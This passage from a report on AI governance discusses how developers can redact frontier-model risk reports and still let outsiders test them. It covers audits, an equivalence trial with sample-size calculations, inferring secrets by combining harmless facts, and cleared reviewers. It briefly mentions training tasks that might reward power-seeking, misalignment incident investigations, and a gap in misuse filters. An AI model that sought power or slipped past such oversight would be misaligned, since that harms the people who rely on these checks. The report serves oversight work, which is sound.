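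The cleared reader also has to decide whether to believe Halden's account of its tests. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits, varying the auditor's access to a model, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power did most to improve estimates of bias, but access to the model's internal workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a false response. These experiments, on small models built for the purpose, suggest that outsiders could replace some redacted results by running more tests of their own, but would need deeper access to tell whether the developer's results were genuine.

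In an August 2026 pilot, AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the arrangement relied on hardware attestation, in which a computer proves which software it is running, but the auditors still had to trust Google for part of the process. A similar arrangement might eventually confirm that a hidden test score lies within a published range without showing anyone the test.

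### The two-group trial

A cleared reader may still misjudge how other people will read the public version, so Halden randomly assigns qualified readers to read either the full version or the public one. Each reader estimates the chance that H3 is dangerous, then says whether they would act on that estimate and whether they can assess each claim. The full version should not mark which passages are secret, since people may give secret evidence extra weight.

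An ordinary significance test would be misleading because a small trial often shows no significant difference even when a redaction has greatly changed readers' estimates. Halden has to use an equivalence test to show that the difference is smaller than a margin it chose in advance.

Readers' estimates may range from one in a thousand to one in two, so the trial compares them on a log10 scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. The calculation needs four assumptions:

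- a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of readers are within a factor of ten of the typical estimate;
- a margin of 0.5, which is a factor of about 3.2;
- a 5% chance of passing a public version whose true effect is exactly at the margin;
- an 80% chance of passing a public version that has no effect at all.

The number of readers in each group is then

n = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ margin² = 2 × 1 × 8.57 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 68.5,

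or 69 per group and 138 in all. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The figure 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failing a harmless version, divided equally between the two directions in which the estimates could appear to differ.

In Halden's first draft, the labels give only the reasons for redaction. Readers of the full version typically put the risk at 14%, and readers of the draft put it at 2.5%. The first estimate is 5.6 times the second, with a 90% confidence interval from about 2.9 to 11. The draft fails because the test requires the whole interval to lie between 1/3.2 and 3.2.

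Halden adds the cleared reader's combined range and recruits 69 new people to read the public version. They typically estimate 12%. The ratio is now about 1.2, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.2, so the new draft passes. If Halden refused to publish the range, it would have to print a statement that readers of the public version cannot assess the 2% figure.

Halden could also keep testing drafts until one passed by luck. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that evaluators specify their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. For this trial, Halden should also state how many drafts it will test.

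The public version can pass even if the two groups would act differently, because estimates within the margin can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. A margin of 0.3, a factor of two, would be safer but take 191 readers per group. If about half the readers would act, showing that the proportions who would act differ by less than ten percentage points would take about 430 readers per group.

### What smaller panels can show

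Halden would struggle to find 69 outsiders it trusted with the full version. The table shows how little a small trial proves when the standard deviation is 1, even if both groups give the same typical estimate.

| Readers per group | True difference could still be a factor of |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 23 | 3.1 |
| 69 | 1.9 |

The public version cannot pass the test with fewer than 23 readers per group, however closely the groups' estimates agree. But a trial with ten per group would usually detect a redaction that changed estimates fifteenfold, so a small panel can still be used to identify a very misleading public version.

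Halden could use fewer cleared readers by making the groups unequal, since 40 readers of the full version and about 240 of the public version give the same precision as 69 of each. It could also ask everyone for an estimate before they read anything. If those first estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the final ones, adjusting for them would reduce the number of readers needed to about 25 per group.

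The design that needs the fewest readers has the same people read the public version first and the full version afterwards. If the standard deviation of the changes in their estimates were 0.5, about 11 cleared readers would be enough. However, people tend to stick to an estimate they have already given, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are. Readers in a panel of any size can also say which passage changed their minds, which Halden needs to know to revise the text.

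Halden could also run the full trial on an old report whose secrets no longer matter, so that anyone qualified could read the full version. This would test its way of labelling redactions, and Halden would not have to recruit 138 people every time it published a report.

### When a description gives away the secret

Halden may object that some labels would reveal what they describe, as METR found with some redactions in its November assessment, or that an alarming label would show attackers that H3 is worth trying to misuse.

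Halden can often answer this by describing the withheld evidence less specifically. Readers can't tell from the combined range of six to ten whether the alarming evidence came from the laboratory trial or from the changes since H2. Halden should also label redactions of reassuring evidence the same way, so that a label alone isn't a warning.

When even the combined range would be dangerous to publish, the procedure lets Halden state instead that readers cannot assess the claim. Readers would then have to rely on the cleared reader, or on a regulator with access to the full text. The statement is also a small clue to what was withheld, but developers can make it less revealing by using it when the withheld evidence is reassuring too.

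### Combining harmless facts

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together, which US lawyers call the mosaic theory. Suppose Halden redacts the total computing power it used to train H3. A supplier has announced that Halden bought 100,000 chips, and the chip's specifications give its speed as 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the risk report includes the seemingly harmless detail that training took 90 days, a competitor can assume that the chips ran at 40% of capacity and estimate the total at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

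Averages can have the same problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments collect sensitive measures of how far AI has automated AI research, potentially as industry-wide aggregates. If four companies' average speed-up is 1.5 and three of them have published figures of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, anyone can work out that the fourth company's is 2.0. Whoever publishes an average therefore has to check what each company has already disclosed.

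Developers can also use the mosaic theory to excuse almost any redaction, because any fact might reveal a secret when combined with others. A developer that relies on the theory should show the cleared reader the other facts and the deduction they allow. The cleared reader could also give an AI model the public version and internet access, and see whether it recovers the secret. If it does, the developer may only need to make one fact less precise. If Halden had written that training took "two to five months", the competitor's estimate would have ranged from about 2 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶.

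### Whether a panel can represent the public

People qualified to read a risk report differ from the public, and sometimes from each other, in predictable ways. If a panel's members worry more about AI than most people do, their risk estimates will be too high by the public's standards.

The two-group trial is partly protected against this because it compares the groups. If every member doubles their estimate, the ratio between the groups stays the same. Shared knowledge is a more serious problem. Biologists might guess what the redacted laboratory trial found, and both groups of biologists could then agree even though the public version misled other readers. Halden should therefore include people who can follow the argument but don't work in the field, and report their results separately.

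Most people will never read the report and will get its conclusion from a news story, so a third group could read only a journalist's summary. If their estimates differ from those of people who read the public version, the problem may be the report's executive summary, which the developer can rewrite without disclosing anything more.

### Moving evidence from redaction to omission

A developer that has to label, defend and test every redaction has a reason to leave sensitive evidence out of the full version. Both groups in the trial would then read nearly the same text and give nearly the same estimates, so the developer would pass the test by making its full report worse.

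The cleared reader can prevent some of this by listing everything relevant that the developer disclosed privately. For example, Anthropic scanned the tasks it used to train Opus 4.6 for signs that they rewarded power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them, although a basic human check found nothing more worrying in those tasks. Under the procedure, any such fact that affected the reviewer's judgment would have to go into the full version. The developer could still redact it from the public version but would have to mark the redaction.

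Reviewers also need a list of what the report should contain, written by someone other than the developer. Evaluators have begun work that could supply one. METR's June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, covers "information relevant for visibility into frontier AI risk", according to its *Updates* page (METR, 2026). A July 2026 note lists the questions that an outside investigation of a misalignment incident should answer. If a report doesn't address something on the list, the developer should have to explain why.

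An AI model with access to internal records can search for omissions quickly. The Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's August report took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them, saying that doing so would have been worthwhile with more time. Under the procedure, the cleared reader would see such criticisms before publication.

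These checks can't reveal anything the developer doesn't know. Anthropic published its February 2026 report during the eleven-month gap in its biological misuse filters, and did not consider the affected platforms, which contractors used to give feedback on its models. Readers of both versions could have agreed with Anthropic's rating at the time, which was that the risk was "very low". After discovering the gap, Anthropic revised its rating for February to "low".
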